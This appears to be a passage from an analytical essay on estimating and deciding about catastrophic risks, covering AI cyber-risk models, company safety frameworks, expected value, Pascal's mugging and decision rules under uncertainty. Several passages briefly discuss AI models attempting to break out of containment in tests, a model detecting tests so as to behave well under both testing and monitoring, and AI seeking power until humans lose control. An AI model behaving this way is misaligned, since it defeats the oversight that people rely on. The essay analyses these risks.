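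*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk is too high. If the calculated probability passed an agreed limit, a company might have to delay a release or accept an audit. The networks can include defences as well as attacks, but their probability tables quickly become large. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

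Other researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment itself. Murray and colleagues describe a version by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, which starts from a systematic list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access and traces how each could lead to harm. It uses the formula

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, given the ability) × P(harm, given misuse)

and places the answer in a broad band instead of giving a precise probability. Bands that each cover a factor of ten or more suit the quality of the evidence much better than a figure like 18.7%. They can't settle a dispute between people whose estimates fall in the same band, but the evidence probably can't either.

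A reactor's parts also have known functions, and an engineer can list most of the ways a pump can fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so nobody has a complete plan of how they work. They found that industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine probabilities with firm guarantees about the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, so AI risk management has to rely more on probabilities than those industries do.

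### Testing a model before the disaster

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against past floods, but the workshop paper reports that AI risk models have no similar record to check against, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Testing the models against even ordinary cyberattacks is difficult, because different sources give very different figures for the damage and incident reports often don't show whether the attackers used AI. Comparison with a world without AI is also getting harder, since criminals increasingly use AI for everything.

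Parts of a model are easier to test. Companies already run experiments in which some beginners get help from an AI and others don't, and researchers could compare the results with the experts' predictions. In the invented example, AI raised the chance of getting into a network from 25% to 30%. An experiment would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. If AI doubled the chance to 50%, about 55 people in each group would be enough. Experiments of a realistic size can therefore show whether experts have badly underestimated how much an AI helps, but they can't confirm the small adjustments that make up most of the model.

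Researchers can also vary each input to see whether the result changes. If the same defence still looks best when the number of attackers is doubled, the exact number doesn't matter for that decision. This test doesn't show whether the model is true, because the results could easily be stable even if the model leaves out the most dangerous kind of attack.

Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may in effect give only a lower limit on the risk, because they cover a small selection of the things that could go wrong. A lower limit can justify a precaution, but showing that an AI is safe enough to release requires an upper limit, like those for the colliders.

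Workshop participants expected that the field would need several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage and still show that the same precaution helps most, just as the teams studying the ammonia plant mostly agreed on which accidents were most likely. GovAI, a research organisation, has built a separate model of one narrow cyber danger, destructive programs that spread by themselves, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main obstacle for attackers as finding rare software flaws that let a program spread without anyone clicking on anything. Testers therefore know which ability to watch for, even if the damage estimate is unreliable.

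### What the rules require and what companies promise

Estimating the risk is becoming a legal matter. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to the workshop paper, the makers of the most advanced AI models are expected under the Code to estimate and model the largest risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and specialists don't agree on which ones qualify.

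California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which state law defines as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because it is much easier to prove that a company exceeded a 1 in 10,000 limit than that it accepted a "severe" risk.

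*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found most of them vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their limits often relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. American aviation rules, by comparison, require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Most of the scorers worked at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk estimates, and they assessed only the companies' written frameworks, not their actions.

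OpenAI's documents also favor words over numbers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable system. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI later called its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for AI that can hack on its own. In May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the European and Californian rules. It states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Estimating a probability is a step forward, but it does not establish how high a probability the company would accept.

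In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument might be that an AI lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop it from using the ability, or that it would not try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors what they do, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them.

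A safety case does not have to produce a probability, but the probabilities of its claims still multiply, as they do for Carlsmith's premises. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims and a reader is 99% sure of each, the reader should be only 82% sure that all of them are true. The layers can also fail from a common cause. For example, a model that can tell when people are testing it might behave well during both the safety tests and the monitoring, which would defeat both layers.

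The attempts to break out are the most promising part for estimating a probability, because each is a trial with a known result. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent attempts without an escape would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 per attempt. The bound would apply only to the models tested and the methods they tried, so a stronger model would need new tests. OpenAI writes that a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why it should not rely on containment alone.

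### Measured inputs and judged ones

In a reactor study, engineers count how often pumps fail and rely on experts mainly where they lack data. Risk models for AI use far less counted data. SaferAI can measure an AI's score on hacking tasks, and it can use case studies and records of attacks to estimate the damage without AI. But experts, human or simulated, estimate how the score relates to real attacks. In the invented example, past records could inform the column without AI, while every difference between the two columns would come from judgement. The part of the result that concerns AI is therefore an expert estimate, even though a computer multiplied the numbers and calculated the range.

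The only calculation in Carlsmith's 5% is the multiplication of expert estimates. The oversight games are closer to a real calculation because others can replay them and check the win rates. But applying their results to a superintelligence takes a judgement, which matters more than all the games together.

Breaking the problem into parts still helps people find out what they disagree about. In Bates's survey, the answers of the 14 self-described experts gave a combined probability of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all 42 respondents. Bates attributes almost all of the difference to one question, whether an AI that had begun to seize power could go on to disempower humanity. The experts put this at 75.9% and the whole group at 57.0%. Using the experts' figure in the whole group's calculation raises the result to about 25%, so the question accounts for a little over half of the gap, less than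 Bates claimed. That explanation is far more specific than the extinction tournament's finding that the two sides had different worldviews.

When a model has separate parts, researchers can also find an error in time to correct it. Suppose SaferAI's experts expected AI to multiply the damage from one type of attack by ten, but losses stayed flat for several years while criminals used AI freely. The researchers could then look for the factor that was too high. They could not do that with Carlsmith's 40% chance that an AI's pursuit of power would grow until humanity lost control. Smaller incidents might show whether AI systems seek power and how quickly people stop them, but someone would still have to judge how relevant a contained incident is to one that nobody could contain.

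## Deciding when only judgements are available

Governments often have to decide whether to take a precaution before anyone can calculate the risk. Suppose that a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, might happen in the next ten years, and that a government can prevent it by spending $10 billion now. Suppose also that experts' estimates of its probability range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

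The usual way to start is with expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If p is the chance of the disaster, the precaution is worth its price when

p × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which means when p is above 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, the expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the price. At 1 in 100 it is $1 trillion, a hundred times the price.

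So the government only needs to know whether the evidence suggests the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000. If two experts say 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, they don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates support the precaution. If one says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, it is worth finding out why they disagree, because only the first estimate supports it.

The rule for combining experts' estimates matters here too. For estimates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the arithmetic mean is well above the threshold for paying, while the geometric mean is exactly at the threshold, 1 in 10,000. It may help to consider how likely the most worried expert is to be right. If the true risk is either that expert's 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the average risk passes the threshold once the expert has about a 1% chance of being right. A government that refuses to pay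 must therefore be about 99% sure that the expert is wrong. It might have grounds for this if, for example, the expert had misread a plan of the site, but a general impression that the expert is an alarmist is not enough.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The threshold falls as the cost of the disaster rises. At $100 quadrillion, it would be 1 in 10 million, and even the most optimistic expert's estimate would justify the precaution. Someone who wants the money spent could then win the argument by describing a worse disaster, without any new evidence.

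*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) takes this to an extreme. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for the one he would give up. Pascal is committed to maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

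Giving lower probabilities to bigger promises may not solve Pascal's problem, as Yudkowsky, who named it, explained in *Pascal's Mugging*. A common way to assign probabilities is to treat complicated claims as less likely than simple ones, but a short expression can stand for a huge number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 equals 7,625,597,484,987, and adding one more arrow gives a number far too long to write out. The stakes can therefore grow enormously while the claim becomes only slightly more complicated, and so only slightly less likely under this method.

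Another remedy is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, but whether a risk falls below it depends on the period the probability covers. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 chance per century is only about 1 in 5 billion per minute, so a person who decided minute by minute would always ignore it. The government's threshold of 1 in 10,000 over ten years is about 1 in 37 million per day.

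Some philosophers defend following expected value even here. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a certain, modest one. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor with £1,500 choosing between two charities. One distributes mosquito nets and will very probably save a life. The other hopes to simulate brains on computers so that life can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. If the possible benefit is large enough, the second charity has the higher expected value.

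One argument for this conclusion starts from the premise that it is always worth accepting a 1% smaller chance of success in return for a benefit ten times as large. After 1,000 such trades, a guaranteed benefit has become a 1 in 23,000 chance of a vastly larger one, and after 5,000 the chance is less than one in a billion trillion. Anyone who still prefers the guaranteed benefit must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

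Wilkinson also argues that rules which avoid fanaticism can make a decision depend on remote events that it cannot affect. For example, if extra happy lives count for less when the world has already contained many, a donor choosing between charities would need to know how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson has since defended this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, which responds to critics.

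These are problems for anyone who rejects expected value, but they don't show that Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion was the right number to use. They also matter little for the government, which has a simpler reason to multiply the probability by the loss. If it faced 1,000 unrelated dangers like this one, each with a risk of 1 in 1,000, the precautions would cost $10 trillion altogether and prevent one $100 trillion loss on average. This reason weakens as probabilities shrink, since nobody will face 10 quadrillion muggers. It also fails for a disaster that ends civilisation, because there would be no later decisions to make up for it.

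### Shrinking a poorly grounded estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping the multiplication but correcting the numbers that go into it. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that people should adjust a rough estimate towards their prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate.

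One of his examples is a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three real 5-star reviews then gets 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. The more evidence there is for a high rating, the less the site reduces it.

For Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky used bell curves. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action is usually around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The mugger's offer has an estimated value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Weighting each number by the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation) gives

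adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

An offer of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and an offer of 1,000 about 0.001, so Pascal should pay less as the mugger promises more.

This result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very unlikely. Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust estimates, but thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for such cases, even on a logarithmic scale. The prior matters a lot in the government's decision. Suppose past warnings suggest a risk of around 1 in a million, give or take a factor of 10, and the worried expert's 1 in 100 could easily be off by a factor of 100. If both are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, combining them gives an average risk of about 1 in 19,000, which is too low to justify the precaution. If past warnings are also uncertain by a factor of 100, the same expert estimate gives an average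 of about 1 in 110. No record of similar warnings is good enough to settle which prior is right.

Karnofsky accepted that people can rarely calculate this adjustment and have to make it by intuition. He preferred intuition to a formula that leaves out most of what they know, though he admitted that it can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He also opposed fixed discounts, such as multiplying an estimate by 10% to allow for error. In the comments, he cited as an example Ord and colleagues' supposition that their own argument about risk calculations was 90% likely to be flawed. A large enough stake always outweighs such a discount, even if the discount looks cautious.

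Luke Muehlhauser gives another reason to shrink estimates in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. People choose the option that looks best, and it often looks best because its value has been overestimated. Suppose officials compare ten precautions that are each worth exactly what they cost, and each estimate of net benefit is typically wrong by $10 billion in either direction. The best-looking precaution will appear to have a net benefit of about $15 billion on average. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) links Karnofsky's essay to this problem, though Karnofsky did not name it. The same problem arises when a company commissions ten safety studies and publishes the most reassuring one.

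### Losses with no upper limit

The loss in the government's case is capped at $100 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied cases where nobody knows how bad things could get. He showed that under certain conditions the expected harm has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The theorem uses a standard assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and that the harm grows without limit as they approach having nothing. If outcomes followed a bell curve whose width everyone knew, terrible outcomes would be so unlikely that the average harm would be finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited record. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the curve a "fat tail", in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.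 For the most extreme outcomes, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the average harm is infinite.

Weitzman illustrated this with rough figures for global warming if governments acted only gradually. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called such numbers "wildly uncertain". Later research suggests that warming this extreme is much less likely, but the theorem does not depend on those figures.

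William Nordhaus, another economist, thought the conditions for the theorem were narrow. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let c be the amount people have left to consume after a disaster. Suppose that as c approaches zero, the probability falls in proportion to cᵏ, while the harm grows in proportion to c^(1−α), where a higher α means a stronger aversion to risk. The expected harm is finite only if

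k + 2 − α > 0

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left-hand side is 1 and the harm is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left-hand side is −0.5 and the harm is infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the harm infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

Nordhaus also found the assumption of unlimited harm unrealistic. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If having nothing left is infinitely bad, people should pay that however small the chance of an impact, even at 1 in 10²⁰. But societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when the cost of removing them is very high. He also pointed out that the worst outcomes don't affect a decision if no available policy could prevent them.

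Weitzman had anticipated the first objection. He agreed that assuming a minimum level of consumption easily removes the infinity, and he made that assumption himself. But the result of the analysis can depend heavily on the minimum, and nobody knows what it should be. If people value avoiding the end of civilisation at 100 times their yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%.

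In the government's case, suppose that 1 in 10,000 of these disasters would be a million times worse than the rest. Someone who counts all future generations might judge extinction to be that much worse. The expected loss then rises about a hundredfold, and the threshold falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. Nearly the whole range of expert estimates is now above the threshold, so the precaution is justified by an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. Nordhaus is right that the infinity results from an assumption, but replacing the infinity with a finite limit does not make the decision much easier.

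### Acting on a range of probabilities

Some economists and philosophers think a person with poor evidence should not use a single probability. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 if the ball drawn matches their bet. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

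No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. In both cases people prefer the bet whose chances they know. These choices violate the consistency conditions in Leonard Savage's proof, but Ellsberg reported that even Savage made similar choices and wanted to stand by them.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a decision rule for such preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The rule uses imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities used when the evidence does not support a single number. A person following it calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. For a bet on black, the worst case is an urn with no black balls, so that person chooses red,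 which has a known chance of one in three. They choose "black or yellow" for the same reason.

The government's worst expected loss is $1 trillion if it does nothing and $10 billion if it pays, so under the rule it should pay. Only the most worried expert's estimate affects this result. If all the others changed their estimates to one in a billion, the result would be the same. Choosing who counts as an expert therefore amounts to making the decision. Gilboa and Schmeidler did not say that the set must include everyone's opinion, but an analyst who leaves out the extremes needs a reason.

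The rule also treats promises and threats differently. If Pascal's range of probabilities for the mugger having magic starts at zero, the worst case for a promised reward is that he has no chance of getting it, so Pascal keeps his wallet. If the mugger threatens an enormous harm instead, the worst case is the highest probability in the range, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. Regret is the difference between the result of an option and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the risk is 1 in a million, paying costs the government $9.9 billion more than doing nothing. If the risk is 1 in 100, doing nothing costs $990 billion more than paying. Paying has the smaller maximum regret, so this rule also favours it. With two options like these, minimax regret leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, which is about 1 in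 200 and depends almost entirely on the upper end.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the result. Suppose the experts' range ran only from 1 in a million to 1.5 in 10,000. A third option is a $25 billion research programme that also prevents the disaster and, if the risk is high, produces knowledge worth $23 billion. The expected costs are:

| Option | Risk is 1 in a million | Risk is 1.5 in 10,000 |
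|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.1 billion | $15 billion |
| Precaution | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Research programme | $25 billion | $2 billion |

Without the programme, the maximum regret is $5 billion for doing nothing and $9.9 billion for the precaution, so the government does nothing. With the programme, the maximum regret for doing nothing rises to $13 billion, because the programme would have cost only $2 billion. The government then buys the precaution, even though the programme has the largest maximum regret of the three, $24.9 billion.

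Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can be inconsistent over time. A person who follows it bets on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn. If the person then learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is between one in three and certainty, while the chance of black is between zero and two in three, so the person now prefers red. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay the same. The person therefore wants to switch after one announcement and doesn't mind switching after the other, despite having rejected "red or yellow" beforehand. Someone who foresees this might even pay not to hear the announcement. A person can avoid the problem by making a plan and sticking to it, but must then sometimes act against the rule.

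Weitzman suggests that a special rule may be unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes. Ordinary expected-value reasoning already makes people much more averse to a poorly understood risk than to a well-understood one, because ignorance raises the probability they assign to extreme losses.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that regulators should not wait for proof of harm before acting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance. Regulation can also cause serious harm, so this version forbids both regulating and not regulating.

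Sunstein defended a narrower principle, that when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, regulators can reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is called maximin. He also wanted regulators to consider the cost of the precaution. Without that condition, the rule has absurd results. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a person who looks only at the worst outcome could never cross a street.

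It is hard to consider cost without bringing probability back in. Under pure maximin, the government would pay anything up to $100 trillion. If officials are willing to pay $10 billion but not $1 trillion, they are acting as if the risk were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, whether or not they have named a probability.

Precautions can also carry catastrophic risks. In 1942 the danger of igniting the atmosphere was a reason to stop work on the atomic bomb, but Compton and his colleagues feared that Germany would build one first. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay *When Not to Use Probabilities* asked how likely the LHC was to save the world, for example through a discovery that prevented a later disaster. The commenter guessed that this was about as likely as the LHC causing doom.

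Suppose the government's precaution has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an equally large disaster. This adds $5 billion to its expected cost and raises the threshold to 1.5 in 10,000. If experts disagree about the precaution's dangers as much as about the original one, then under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the government should no longer take the precaution, because the worst expected loss is $1 trillion without it and $1.01 trillion with it. Defenders of precaution can reply that the two dangers are seldom so evenly matched. This is often true, but showing it requires comparing their probabilities.

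### Options that work across many models

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for cases where experts can't agree on a model. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, instead of choosing a probability and finding the best option for it. They look for what the futures where the plan fails have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. A water agency in southern California used the method to find out which changes in climate and supply would make its long-term plan fail.

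In the government's case, suppose there is also a partial precaution that costs $2 billion and prevents 90% of the possible loss. The expected costs are:

| Option | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Partial precaution | $2 billion | $3 billion | $102 billion |
| Full precaution | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

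The partial precaution is the best of the three if the risk is between about 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 1,250. It wastes at most $2 billion if the risk is tiny, but it fails badly if the most worried expert is right. Officials could buy it now and agree in advance to buy the rest if evidence appears that the risk is above 1 in 1,250. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise choosing policies that would be worth having even if the risk is negligible, though such policies may not do enough if the risk is high.

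Robust decision making still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which futures to include and what counts as acceptable. The fact that a plan works in 95% of the futures means little unless those futures are about equally likely, which is the kind of claim the method was meant to avoid. The method also gives no protection against a disaster that none of the models include. Its main advantage is that people who disagree about the risk may still agree on where a plan fails.

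### Whether to make up numbers

All the expected values so far use probabilities that experts estimated rather than calculated. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky advised against inventing such numbers in most cases. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He argued that someone with only a gut feeling should usually keep it as a feeling, because the brain may handle uncertainty better without words. For example, a fielder catches a ball without calculating a probability for each place it could land.

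Yudkowsky's example was a conference speaker who made an argument like Ord and colleagues' about the LHC. The speaker put the chance that the safety case was flawed at 1 in 1,000 or more, and gave the same minimum for the chance of disaster if it was. Yudkowsky objected to the "air of authority" that the numbers gave to a vague worry, not to saying that the safety case might be wrong. The numbers also made it seem that one more physics paper might settle the matter, though the speaker could have said the same about any paper. He proposed debating a general rule instead, such as whether to ban every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe for certain, so that people would remember more past cases and see more of the consequences.

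Yudkowsky admitted that his views were inconsistent. He would be more alarmed by a machine with a known 1 in a million chance of destroying the world than by the LHC, but he did not think he could make a million statements as secure as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. A commenter on *When Not to Use Probabilities* argued that these views committed him to preferring each of two options to the other, so that a clever trader could take his money. In his essay, Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by arguing that accuracy matters more than consistency. He compares changing a number just to make it fit to altering one of two conflicting maps without checking the ground.

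Scott Alexander defended rough numbers in Slate Star Codex's *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). If someone guesses that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking each month and the true figure is 20%, the guess is still more useful than no information. The alternative to a rough number is usually an intuition, which can be much further off. Most doctors given a problem about breast cancer screening think that a woman with a positive test has about an 80% chance of cancer, when the correct answer is 7.8%. A doctor who guessed how common the disease is and did the arithmetic would usually get closer. Intuitions can also miss differences in scale, as in an experiment where people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

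Words also hide disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander points out that reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", though one is far less likely than the other. The government's experts could all call the disaster "very unlikely", and nobody would notice that only half of them thought it likely enough to justify paying.

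Rough numbers help less when people don't understand the situation. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* compares a poker player who knows the deck, and can gain a lot from working out the odds, with a person who has never heard of a card game and would be calculating from a confused picture of what could happen. Theorems like Savage's don't settle whether people should write the numbers down, because they don't require it, as Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset*.

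Commenters on both essays suggested ways to use invented numbers safely. Robin, replying to Yudkowsky, recommended picking a number and being very willing to revise it, because the greatest danger is staying too close to the first guess. On Slate Star Codex, commenters recommended varying the numbers to see whether the conclusion changes, and working out which values would support each choice. One also advised being wary of surprising conclusions that depend on a probability below 1 in 10,000.

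That is exactly the government's threshold, so its case is about as extreme as any in which rough numbers can reasonably be used. Engineers and economists can supply the $10 billion and $100 trillion figures and the threshold. The experts then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold, which is easier to defend than a claim that the risk is 1 in 3,700. Yudkowsky's warning applies much more strongly if the threshold is one in a billion.

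### Reporting confidence beside the probability

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Alexander gives the example of two coins, one known to be fair and one that may be biased in an unknown direction. Both have a 50% chance of heads. He thinks this is no more a defect in probabilities than in words, since an expert and a teenager can both answer "I'm not sure", and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. But officials often can't question the people whose estimates they read in a report.

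The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser recommend reporting confidence separately from the probability estimate. Their main example, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), is the search for Osama bin Laden. In 2011 American officials' estimates of the chance that he was living in a particular compound in Pakistan ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such a range can always be reduced to a single estimate for the decision at hand. A statement of confidence is most useful when it shows how much new information might change the estimate.

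Two reports might both put the risk of the government's disaster at 1 in 5,000. One says that further research is unlikely to change the figure. The other says that a six-month test would probably move it to either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Both reports would support paying if the government had to decide today, but only the second gives the government a reason to consider doing the test first.

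Experts still have to predict how much they will change their minds, and they may be overconfident about that too. Readers can also mistake low confidence for low probability. A minister who reads "1 in 5,000, low confidence" might ignore the danger, even though the true risk could easily be 1 in 100.

### Paying for information and waiting

The value of information is the improvement it makes to a decision, and sometimes people can estimate it. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the risk is 1 in 100 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 1,000, so without more information they should pay the $10 billion. If a perfect study could tell them which figure was right, they would pay only 10% of the time. Their expected cost, including the small loss they still risk in the other cases, would be

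0.1 × $10 billion + 0.9 × $0.1 billion = $1.09 billion

The study would therefore be worth up to about $8.9 billion.

An imperfect study is worth nothing if officials should buy the precaution whatever it finds. If a study gave the right answer 90% of the time, a reassuring result would still leave a 1.2% chance that the risk was 1 in 100. The average risk would then be about 1 in 8,000, which is above the threshold for buying the precaution. A study that raised as many false alarms but missed only 1% of real dangers would be worth about $7 billion. When the possible loss is so much larger than the cost of the precaution, a study's value depends mainly on how rarely it gives false reassurance.

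Waiting for a study can cost more than the study is worth. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, a year's delay has an expected cost of about $10 billion, so officials should not wait a year for a study worth $7 billion. Waiting for a one-month study would have an expected cost of only about $0.8 billion.

Delay does much less harm when the danger comes from something that nobody has switched on yet, because people lose only the benefits of having it sooner. Developers can also proceed in stages, for example by running a machine at low power first, or by releasing a product to a few users and checking the results. Stages are most useful before a step that nobody can reverse. They give no protection if the first stage can already cause the catastrophe, or if small trials differ from the full version in whatever way makes it dangerous. A long safe trial can then make people more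 confident even though they are no safer. Delay can also be useless if a less careful rival carries on.

### Setting the limit first and choosing who estimates

Officials can set a limit on acceptable risk before they see the estimate, which makes it harder to move the limit to suit the result. Kent did something like this for colliders when he derived a limit from existing rules on nuclear waste. A limit can also reduce argument, since every estimate on the same side of it leads to the same decision.

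But a limit known in advance can influence the estimate, as may have happened with the AEC's one in a million for reactors and the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle. Withholding the limit from the people making the estimate can reduce the problem, though this is difficult when the limit is public. A fixed limit can also be wasteful if it ignores costs. A 1 in 20,000 risk of losing $100 trillion falls below the government's threshold, but it would be worth removing if the precaution cost $1 billion.

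The estimate should preferably not come from people who gain from the answer, as it often did at the AEC and CERN. Outsiders have less reason to reach a convenient result, but they may have other motives. For example, a regulator has a reason to exaggerate the risk if the public will blame it for a disaster but never thank it for a useful technology. Outsiders also know less about how the technology works and often have to get their data from the people who run it.
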